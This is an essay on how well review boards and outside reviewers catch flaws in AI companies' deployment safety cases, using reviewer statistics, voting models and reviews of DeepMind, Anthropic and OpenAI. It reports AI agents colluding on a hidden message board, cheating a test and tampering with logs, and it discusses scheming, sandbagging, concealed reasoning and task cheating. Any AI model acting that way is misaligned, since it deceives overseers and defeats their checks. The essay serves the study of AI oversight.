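A sixth member of the same kind raises the board's total from 58% to 59%. An independent outsider who finds 30% of all flaws, including those in the blind spot, raises it to 71%. The outsider is no better a reviewer than the others but misses different flaws. Even a weak outsider who finds only 10% of flaws would raise the total to 62%, so a board with five similar experts should probably add an outsider rather than a sixth similar expert.

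However, the outsider has to be independent in practice, and different training won't make her independent if she sees only the same ten-page summary as everyone else.

A board can't easily tell from its own results that it has a blind spot. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) describes capture-recapture, which estimates how many defects remain in a document from the overlap between reviewers' findings. The simplest version estimates the total by multiplying the numbers that two reviewers found and dividing by the number that both found. If there are 100 flaws and two independent reviewers find 30 each, both will find about 9 of the same ones, and the estimate is 30 × 30 ÷ 9 = 100, which is correct. Two reviewers with the shared blind spot also find 30 each, but 15 are the same, so the estimate is 60. Together they have found 45 flaws, which they would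 believe was three quarters of the total when it was less than half.

Counting answered objections has the same weakness. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases, the broader family of structured arguments that includes safety cases. The interviewees most commonly gained confidence in a case through peer review, raising defeaters (objections to the case), and checklists. In its survey of methods, the paper describes a proposed score that gives the number of defeaters resolved out of the number raised. A company could score 20 out of 20 even if nobody had thought of the most serious defeater.

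### From noticing a flaw to stopping a release

A board finds a flaw when any member notices it, but several members may have to object before the board stops the release. Suppose a safety case contains one serious flaw, and the board stops the release only if at least three of its five members notice the flaw unaided. If each member independently has a 30% chance of noticing it (*p* = 0.3), the board stops the release only 16% of the time. A single reviewer with the power to stop it would do so 30% of the time. Discussion before the vote could raise or lower the board's figure.

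Majority votes owe part of their good reputation to the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns an odd number of people voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each person is independently right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If five people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time.

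If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse than a smaller one. That is the case here, because a reviewer who notices a flaw 30% of the time votes correctly on a flawed case only 30% of the time. A board of 25 such reviewers, deciding by majority vote, would stop the release less than 2% of the time. A shared blind spot also violates the theorem's other condition, that votes be independent.

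The theorem does hold for sound cases if reviewers seldom object to them by mistake. Say that each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound cases. At least one of five then objects in 23% of sound cases, but three or more do so in only about 0.1%. The choice of voting rule therefore matters at least as much as the number of seats:

| Rule | Flawed cases stopped, independent reviewers | Flawed cases stopped, shared blind spot | Sound cases stopped |
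|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of five can stop it | 83% | 58% | 23% |
| Two of five must object | 47% | 49% | 2% |
| Three of five must object | 16% | 30% | 0.1% |

On these numbers, requiring two of five members to object works better than a single reviewer on both counts. The blind spot hurts most when any one member can stop a release, because that rule depends on one member seeing what the others missed. The blind spot helps the majority rule, because members who can see a flaw notice it half the time and so more often notice it together.

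Suppose again that 10 of 100 proposed deployments are unsafe, each because of one such flaw. Replacing a single reviewer with a board whose independent members can each stop a release cuts false approvals from 7 to fewer than 2, but raises false refusals from 4 or 5 to about 20. Ignoring delay, this is worthwhile only if a false approval does at least about three times as much harm as a false refusal.

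The board could also treat an objection as a question that the company must answer before release. If members withdraw their mistaken objections after hearing the answer, those objections mostly cause extra work and delay. This seems a better use of five reviewers than having them vote without discussion.

### Errors planted in medical papers

A *p* of 0.3 is close to what researchers have measured at medical journals by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers reported. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors. No one spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review article. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring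 reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number of errors found.

In a larger trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) studied 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They sent each reviewer three papers, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. The researchers randomly assigned some reviewers to a training workshop and others to a self-taught course, but the training had only a slight effect.

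Individual reviewers varied widely around those averages. Almost a quarter of reviewers found one major error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the paper with the lowest average, compared with the roughly 1.4 expected if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding every error. Some reviewers were therefore more able or more careful than others, and a company that relies on a single reviewer may get one who finds few flaws. Since short courses barely help, a board might do better to test candidates on a few planted flaws and pick the ones who find them.

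Some errors were also harder to find than others. In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. They were particularly poor at noticing errors about the study's context. Five reviewers would therefore probably find less than the 83% that the formula gives, though how much less can't be calculated from the published averages.

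Counts of reported errors may also understate how many reviewers notice. One reviewer in the eight-error experiment later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more. Stopping there is sensible when a paper is hopeless, and three fatal flaws would be enough to stop a deployment too. But if a company fixed those three and resubmitted, the board would still have to find any remaining flaws.

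Another experiment came closer to testing whether reviewers notice poorly grounded reasons. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts that researchers sent out a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% of reviewers did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions. This corresponds to a *p* of 0.32 for arguably the most basic question a board could ask about a safety case.

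Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. With a *p* of 0.2, five independent reviewers would find 67%. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an editorial on a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a trial report. It is unclear whether 95% is the average for each reader, in which case more readers would have solved much of the problem, or the share that all 260 missed together, in which case even that many readers were not enough.

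Members of a review board would have some advantages over journal reviewers, who normally work alone from a manuscript. A board could question the company and ask for its test records. But medicine has had decades to work out what a good trial looks like, while researchers have had much less time to work out how to test whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. These experiments make 0.3 a reasonable guess for a competent person reading a document, but *p* for frontier AI safety cases could easily be higher or lower.

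### Giving reviewers different perspectives

One remedy for shared blind spots is to give each reviewer a different job. Basili, Green and colleagues tested this in the 1990s with software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and described the results in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. The developers read requirements documents, which set out what a planned program should do. The researchers had planted 29 defects in a 17-page document about a cash machine, 27 in one about a parking garage, and 15 in each of two documents about flight software.

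The developers first reviewed documents in their usual way. They then learned perspective-based reading, in which each person reads as a designer, tester or user of the program, and used it to review different documents. Each reader produces something while reading. The tester, for example, devises a test for every requirement and checks whether the document contains enough information to run it. Everyone worked alone, and the researchers simulated teams by pooling the findings of one designer, one tester and one user.

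The teams that used perspectives found significantly more of the defects. In Regnell and colleagues' summary, individuals did better with the new method on the cash machine and garage documents but not on NASA's own, while the simulated teams did better on both sets of documents. This is consistent with team members finding different defects. But everyone used the new method second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The many simulated teams were also combinations of the same 25 or so people.

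Regnell and colleagues then tested directly whether reviewers who read from different perspectives find different defects. They assigned 30 master's students at Lund University to read the cash machine and garage documents as designers, testers or users. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how fast they found them, or which ones they found. A simulation indicated that 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences. The researchers concluded that reading from several perspectives may cover no more of a document than reading from one, though they wanted further studies.

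They also list nine earlier experiments on giving reviewers specific reading tasks. Five found that the tasks helped, two found that they didn't, one was inconclusive, and one only compared two versions of perspective-based reading. Much of the disagreement may come from confusing whether having a task helps a reader find more defects with whether readers with different tasks find different defects. A reader with a task may work harder and find more defects, even if a reader with another task finds the same ones. One of the five favourable experiments, with 51 participants at Kaiserslautern, fits this explanation. Readers with assigned perspectives did better than readers without them, but readers with different perspectives did not differ significantly in the kinds of defect they caught. Together with the Lund result, this suggests that the benefit came mainly from having a definite task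 and only a little, if at all, from the variety of tasks.

Assigning each reader a type of defect to look for may work better than assigning a viewpoint. In an experiment with 48 participants in Maryland, readers found more of the defects they were told to look for and no fewer of the others. A repetition with 18 professional developers at Lucent confirmed this, but one with 30 participants in Bari did not. A review board could easily give its members tasks that are much more specific than "think like a regulator". For example, one member could look for signs that the model concealed its ability during tests, and another could check whether the sample sizes support the conclusions.

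The Lund result is weaker evidence against recruiting members from different fields, because asking a student to read as a tester doesn't give the student a tester's knowledge. A virologist and a security engineer bring different knowledge to a safety case even without assigned perspectives.

### A developer and an operator review each other

Kuramitsu (2015), in *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, describes a review by people who actually had different jobs. He owned an online system on which university students wrote and submitted programs. One firm developed it and another ran it. The developer and then the operator wrote arguments that their part of the service was dependable. The other parties, including an instructor from a different institution who represented users, could challenge those arguments.

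The operator, an engineer with more than ten years' experience, raised nine objections to the developer's case. For example, when the developer claimed that students' work would never be lost because the system stored it in a code repository, the operator pointed out that a disk could fail and there were no backups. There was no time to redesign the storage, so he agreed to make regular backups himself. A reviewer's stake in the outcome doesn't always weaken a review. The operator had good reason to be thorough because he would have to run whatever the developer built. But he sometimes demanded almost more evidence than the developer could produce, and Kuramitsu often had to settle their disagreements.

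The owner and the instructor challenged the operator's own case less. They trusted his expertise and asked for little beyond a help desk. They revised his case twice, compared with ten revisions of the developer's. Nobody objected to his claim that the servers could expand to handle more traffic, though he had never tested this with real traffic.

The service then went down in the middle of a class. The operator first suspected software bugs, and the developer did find some, which misled them. It took three weeks to discover that traffic had grown faster than the servers could expand. The assumptions at the top of the case were also wrong. Everyone had accepted that about 100 students would submit work from home, with at most five connected at once, but about 40 students in a classroom used the system at the same time.

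The untested claim and the wrong assumption are different failures. The other parties lacked the expertise to test the claim, because only the person making it understood server capacity. The *n* in the formula is therefore the number of members who can assess a particular claim, which may be much smaller than the number of seats. A five-member board with one biologist has one reviewer for most of a safety case's claims about pathogens, and if she works for the company, it has no outside reviewer for those claims. The wrong assumption was a shared blind spot, since all the parties had started from it.

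This was a single project, the author owned the system, and no lone reviewer examined the same case for comparison. That makes it weak evidence of how often multi-party reviews succeed, though it is still good evidence of how one can fail. It suggests that an AI company should find reviewers who can check its assumptions about how a model will be used, as well as its test results. If a safety case assumes that customers will use a model in a certain way, the board should include someone who has watched customers use one.

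### Language models as extra reviewers

Human reviewers also run out of time. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. People reviewing a case that long may check its presentation without checking its argument. A language model can read all of it, and a board can run as many copies of the model as it can pay for.

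Yu and colleagues turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases into formal rules and used them to write instructions for four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models then reviewed cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models detected and described some real problems, but they also invented things and made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews.

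All four models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk. A more lasting limitation is that the study rated the models' comments for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, while a board would also need to know what share of known flaws a model finds and how many of those flaws the board's human members miss.

If a model finds 30% of all flaws independently of the people, adding it to the five members with a shared blind spot raises their total from 58% to 71%, just as adding the human outsider did. If the model has the same blind spot, the total rises only to 59%. A model could score very well on a general test of reviewing and still have that blind spot.

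Models are also likely to miss the same flaws as each other. Five runs of one model will differ a little by chance, but all five will miss any flaw that the model cannot recognise. Models from different developers should have fewer misses in common, but they are trained on much of the same public text by similar methods, so it would be rash to treat them as independent in the formula. The danger is greatest if a company uses one model both to help write a safety case and to review it, because the model may miss the same weak step both times.

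False objections add up quickly when a board can afford many reviewers. If 20 independent model reviews each have a 5% chance of raising a false objection to a sound case, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Someone has to check each objection, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that AI agents' confident output could be wrong. A board could limit this work by asking models to give a page reference and a reason for each objection, and by leaving the decision to people.

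A board can test models on hundreds of safety cases with planted flaws, too many for human experts to review without tiring. It could measure how many flaws each model finds, how often it objects to sound steps, and which flaws it finds that the human members miss. The test cases would have to be new, because a model's training data may include published cases and discussions of their flaws.

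## What outside reviews of AI companies' safety arguments have found

Journal papers and software requirements are only substitutes for the documents an AI review board would read. The closest we have to direct evidence comes from outsiders who reviewed real safety arguments by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or investigated a failure at OpenAI. They found weaknesses every time, but none of them was deciding whether to release a model, and none of the projects included a lone reviewer for comparison.

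### DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed that argument. Each worked on the review about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from public documents.

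DeepMind's argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act against the company's wishes without its overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as whether it is in a test.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

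DeepMind argues that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, that its model lacks at least one of them, and that the model therefore cannot cause severe harm. The argument is logically valid, and it means DeepMind does not have to show that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests of the model. But if a model can cause severe harm without much stealth, even good test results would not support the conclusion.

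The reviewers therefore asked where the stealth requirement came from. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the analogy, with no formal threat model or worked examples.

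They then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without any special stealth, and put forward two:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the British economy alone at up to £2.3 billion.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

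In both cases a single bad change got through a company's normal controls, and nobody had to hide anything.

The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples are good but not decisive. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it was writing about deliberate sabotage. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, which falls short of that threshold. In another paper DeepMind had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and even the CrowdStrike outage may not meet that standard. Still, a misaligned model that could push out one bad update would only have to get past one ordinary check, and it might pass the result off as a mistake. DeepMind had not shown that this requires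 the stealth of the most skilled humans.

The reviewers raised many other defeaters. Several of them concern things that a board could settle by asking the company:

- DeepMind wrote that the safety case covered internal deployment, but not whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.
- It was unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools, memory and access to internal systems.
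- DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months. Over those months, however, its engineers would be improving some of the same abilities that the case said were missing, because planning and an understanding of context also make a model more useful.
- DeepMind listed some defeaters itself and judged that the case would hold anyway, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

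For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers also checked the two sources that DeepMind cited for the need for basic situational awareness. They thought the sources showed that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but not that "basic" was the right threshold.

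### How high the reviewers set the bar

The team used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. The reviewers argued that testing a model's behaviour without understanding its inner workings cannot on its own give enough assurance for a deployment that could do severe harm. If they are right, it's doubtful that any safety case of this kind for a frontier model could pass today, and a board that adopted the standard would refuse nearly every deployment.

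Other safety engineers support the reviewers' view. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly defend a finished model at the point of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because its designers reduced the risk at every stage, and that testing is only one step in the argument for its safety. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. But aviation engineers understand why engines fail far better than anyone understands why language models behave as they do. Barrett and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field rather than a failing peculiar to DeepMind.

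The reviewers were not neutral about their own approach either. Robin Bloomfield helped to develop Assurance 2.0, and one aim of the project was to investigate the value of external review. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, as an appointed challenger would. This is a reasonable way to counter a company's bias towards its own product, but their list of defeaters is a one-sided case against the system's safety, and a board would still have to judge it.

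A review board would also have to know how a company had used the safety case it was judging. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used its safety case in any deployment decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the released model, cites the safety case, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the safety case was only research, the reviewers held it to a standard it was never meant to meet. If it did inform the release, the decision relied on a poorly supported assumption about stealth. Barrett and colleagues report no changes that DeepMind made in response.

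### What six separate readings had already found

An appendix to the DeepMind review contains its most useful evidence for judging boards. Members studied the review method one week, and the next week each read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before any discussion. Their combined lists already contained many of the points they spent the next six weeks developing, and they could already see that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering spotted problems more readily.

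The structured work mostly turned doubts into arguments that DeepMind would have to answer. At this stage, the team searched for counter-examples, checked DeepMind's sources and identified four ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm. Members also built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify deployment. The two members who formally weighed the test evidence found that the exercise made them think harder, but its outputs were not directly useful.

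When the team went back to its first lists at the end, it also found several significant doubts that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be able to do it in part. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth if the company's monitoring doesn't work, which is arguably a simpler objection to the first branch than the CrowdStrike or Knight Capital incidents. A board could avoid overlooking such doubts with little effort by keeping every member's first list and going through it before the vote.

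Barrett and colleagues write that the early doubts covered this much ground "at least when aggregated across the observations of all the team". This suggests that no single reviewer had all the doubts, which favours using several. The link with experience weakens that case, since one expert might have matched several newcomers. The team could have largely settled this by publishing how many doubts each member listed and how much the lists overlapped. Those numbers would also have allowed a rough capture-recapture estimate of what all six missed, though shared blind spots would have made it less reliable.

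The exercise also suggests that an initial rejection could take less than four person-months. The reviewers write that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case for problems they found very early, and asked for the missing information before spending more time. They had to write their own definition of severe harm and account of the risks because they had no one to ask.

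### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR, by contrast, could ask Anthropic questions when it reviewed the company's risk arguments. The reviews involved long exchanges, so they show more about how a company responds to criticism.

The first of these arguments, published in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the report as practice for duties its safety policy might impose in future. Both models were already in use, so no release depended on the report.

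METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low but criticises some of the reasoning. One of Anthropic's three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task. Training could teach a model not to write such thoughts down, almost as an instinct. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

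METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Some concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model penalized in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and overseers could then infer less from reasoning that looks clean. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report.

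This is the clearest example in these reviews of an outsider showing that a reason was poorly supported. METR exposed the problem with a follow-up question and didn't need a new experiment, but it had to know that the question was worth asking. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team was reviewing the same report at about the same time. METR does not report whether that team had noticed the problem, so we cannot tell whether a purely internal review would have caught it.

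METR had to take other answers largely on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To catch misstatements, it also planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact people privately, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

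### The two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 METR began reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two versions, one for the report METR first received on 11 February and one for Anthropic's 3 March revision. Comparing them shows unusually clearly what a company changes in response to criticism.

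In both versions METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its first main objection was that Anthropic's tests of the model's goals relied on artificial scenarios, which the model could probably recognise as tests. METR had also seen the model misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. Its second main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do.

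METR asked more than two dozen questions, and it withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones because of Anthropic's revisions. For example, Anthropic had originally argued as if misaligned goals could come only from reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that other stages of training could produce them too. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. But METR kept both of its main objections and its "uncertain" rating. Both versions of its review also recommend that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the sessions in which its staff use Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10%. The criticism improved Anthropic's argument within three weeks, but METR's reviews record no new safeguard.

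The second objection involved a survey of 16 employees, which was Anthropic's main basis for ruling out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Three employees had at first answered that this was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In March METR criticised the follow-up because it might have pressured the five, but repeated that all of them had changed their answers.

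METR found that this was wrong when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research, which used the same survey. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of the follow-up, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR had missed the error in March, when it had the unredacted sabotage report, and corrected it in May after seeing more of the underlying material.

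The survey questions also had weaknesses, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only the answers that implied higher risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 employees had misread the question in the reassuring direction. METR asked for a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

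METR judged that the evidence in the Risk Report did not establish that the risk was very low, and wrote that on this evidence alone it would "likely disagree" with that conclusion. It eventually agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science.

| Anthropic's argument | Did METR accept the conclusion? | Main weakness | Issues before and after revision |
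|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Yes | The model might hide simple bad intentions | Significant: 6, then 3. Minor: 17, then 9 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Yes | The model might recognise tests, and there was little evidence of its limits | 2 significant and 6 minor issues withdrawn |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Yes, because of outside evidence | The staff survey | 1 significant and 1 minor issue withdrawn, for changes METR expected |

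The figures in the last column make the process look a little better than it was. METR withdrew the two issues in the bottom row because it expected Anthropic to correct the text by mentioning the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that the survey asked about.

### Right conclusions for weak reasons

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar verdict. It agreed with Anthropic that this later model probably fell below the company's CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but added that evaluation at this level would likely be too shallow for more powerful models.

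One explanation for the pattern is that the models were safe enough for the companies' conclusions to be true even when the arguments were weak. Another is that outsiders are reluctant to reject a company's conclusion. METR labels an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with a report's key conclusion, and it labeled no issue critical in these three reviews. The first explanation seems more likely for Opus 4.6, given how many people had used it by then. But it offers little reassurance about the next model, because a company that faces no consequences for a weak survey has less reason to build a better test.

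Timing matters even more for a board that decides before release. In both March and May, METR drew confidence from the public having already used Opus 4.6 without a major incident. A board ruling on the release would not have had that evidence. By its own account, METR would probably have asked for much more information about automated research without it, and might have rejected the argument if the answers were poor. In hindsight, stopping the model would have looked like a false refusal, but asking Anthropic to repeat the survey with better questions and more staff would have taken perhaps a week or two.

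### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face let outsiders examine a failure rather than a prediction. OpenAI published its findings in August, on the same day that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, published a joint report. Redwood's only contributor was Ryan Greenblatt, who was working under contract to METR, so the two organisations don't count as independent reviewers of each other.

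According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the joint report was 91. OpenAI presented the results of its internal investigation into how the agents had escaped. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents had behaved and why.

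The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had shared an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt writes in his summary that within four hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The difference in emphasis affects what a company should do next. OpenAI could fix a containment failure with stronger barriers, but these would leave the cause in place if training had made the agents willing to cheat and recruit each other. A board could ask for proof that the barriers hold. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers leaned towards the training explanation and warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents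 as agents become more capable. A board that read only an account of how the agents escaped might approve the next deployment once engineers had blocked the escape route.

It is harder to tell how much the outsiders found that OpenAI did not already know. OpenAI supplied the records and, as one investigator recalls on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revealed some facts itself at the security conference Black Hat about a week after the outsiders began work. The outsiders clearly added a longer public account with a different focus, written by people who did not have to defend OpenAI's engineering.

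OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues say their report covers 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigators could not establish how often agents had done similar things earlier in training. METR later listed what a full investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It said investigators should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. For the deepest investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. This would directly test a cause that transcripts can only suggest.

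### The comparison that is missing

None of this work shows how much better several reviewers are than one, because none of it was a controlled comparison of one reviewer with a panel on an AI company's deployment justification. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case spent four person-months on it, and a single expert with four months might have found as much. METR's reviews came from a team within one organisation. Barrett and colleagues knew of no work closer to their own than METR's reviews, which had no control group either.

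The companies also influenced which arguments outsiders saw. DeepMind chose to publish its safety case and Anthropic chose to involve METR, so both were probably readier for criticism than a company that does neither. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's two 2026 reviews but vetoed neither. METR was free to tell the public that the reviews were under way, so a suppressed review would have been hard to hide. Anthropic no longer has this veto under the access arrangement of October 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report when thezvi (2026) commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

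Nobody has reported that any of these reviews delayed or stopped a release. They did lead to a corrected statement about training, clearer arguments and a more accurate account of a survey. These changes improved the reasons companies gave, which may lead to better decisions later. Every flaw the reviewers found concerned weak evidence or unclear claims. No reviewer reported an improper reason, but they mostly read arguments and test results, which rarely reveal one.

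Researchers could feasibly run a proper experiment by planting several flaws in a published safety case, such as DeepMind's, and giving it to single reviewers and to panels. Each panel would have the same total number of hours as a single reviewer, so that it couldn't do better simply by working longer. At the pace of the DeepMind review, ten panels and ten single reviewers would need about 80 person-months, which is expensive. Most of that cost is avoidable, since the six reviewers in the DeepMind review raised many of their doubts on a first reading. Giving each single reviewer six days, and each member of a six-person panel one day, would take 120 working days in total. Researchers could also record whether each reviewer would have approved the deployment, which none of the reviews so far has measured.

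## How discussion and voting change a board's decision

A board member who notices a flaw in a deployment justification still has to mention it, persuade her colleagues that it matters, and win the vote or convince whoever decides. If five members each independently notice a flaw 30% of the time and vote without talking, a majority stops the release only 16% of the time. Discussion could raise that figure, because members who saw the flaw can explain it to the rest, but groups often spend their meetings on other topics.

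### Groups dwell on what everyone already knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. They made Candidate A the best by giving him eight attractive qualities and the others four each. All three had four unattractive qualities. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member learned all of A's weaknesses but only two of his strengths, and no two members knew the same strengths. Together, the four members still had all the information, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that what each had read might differ.

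Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Psychologists call this kind of divided information a hidden profile, because no member can identify the best option from her own information.

Where the researchers had divided the information to favour candidate B, the share of members who mistakenly preferred him rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances of coming up. If each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members comes up 87% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one.

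Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups with information divided among their members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone knew everything, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later experiment on group decisions. The later paper adds that larger groups typically talk for longer and spend more of that time on shared information, but don't necessarily bring out more of what only one member knows. A board therefore can't rely on adding members alone to bring out that information.

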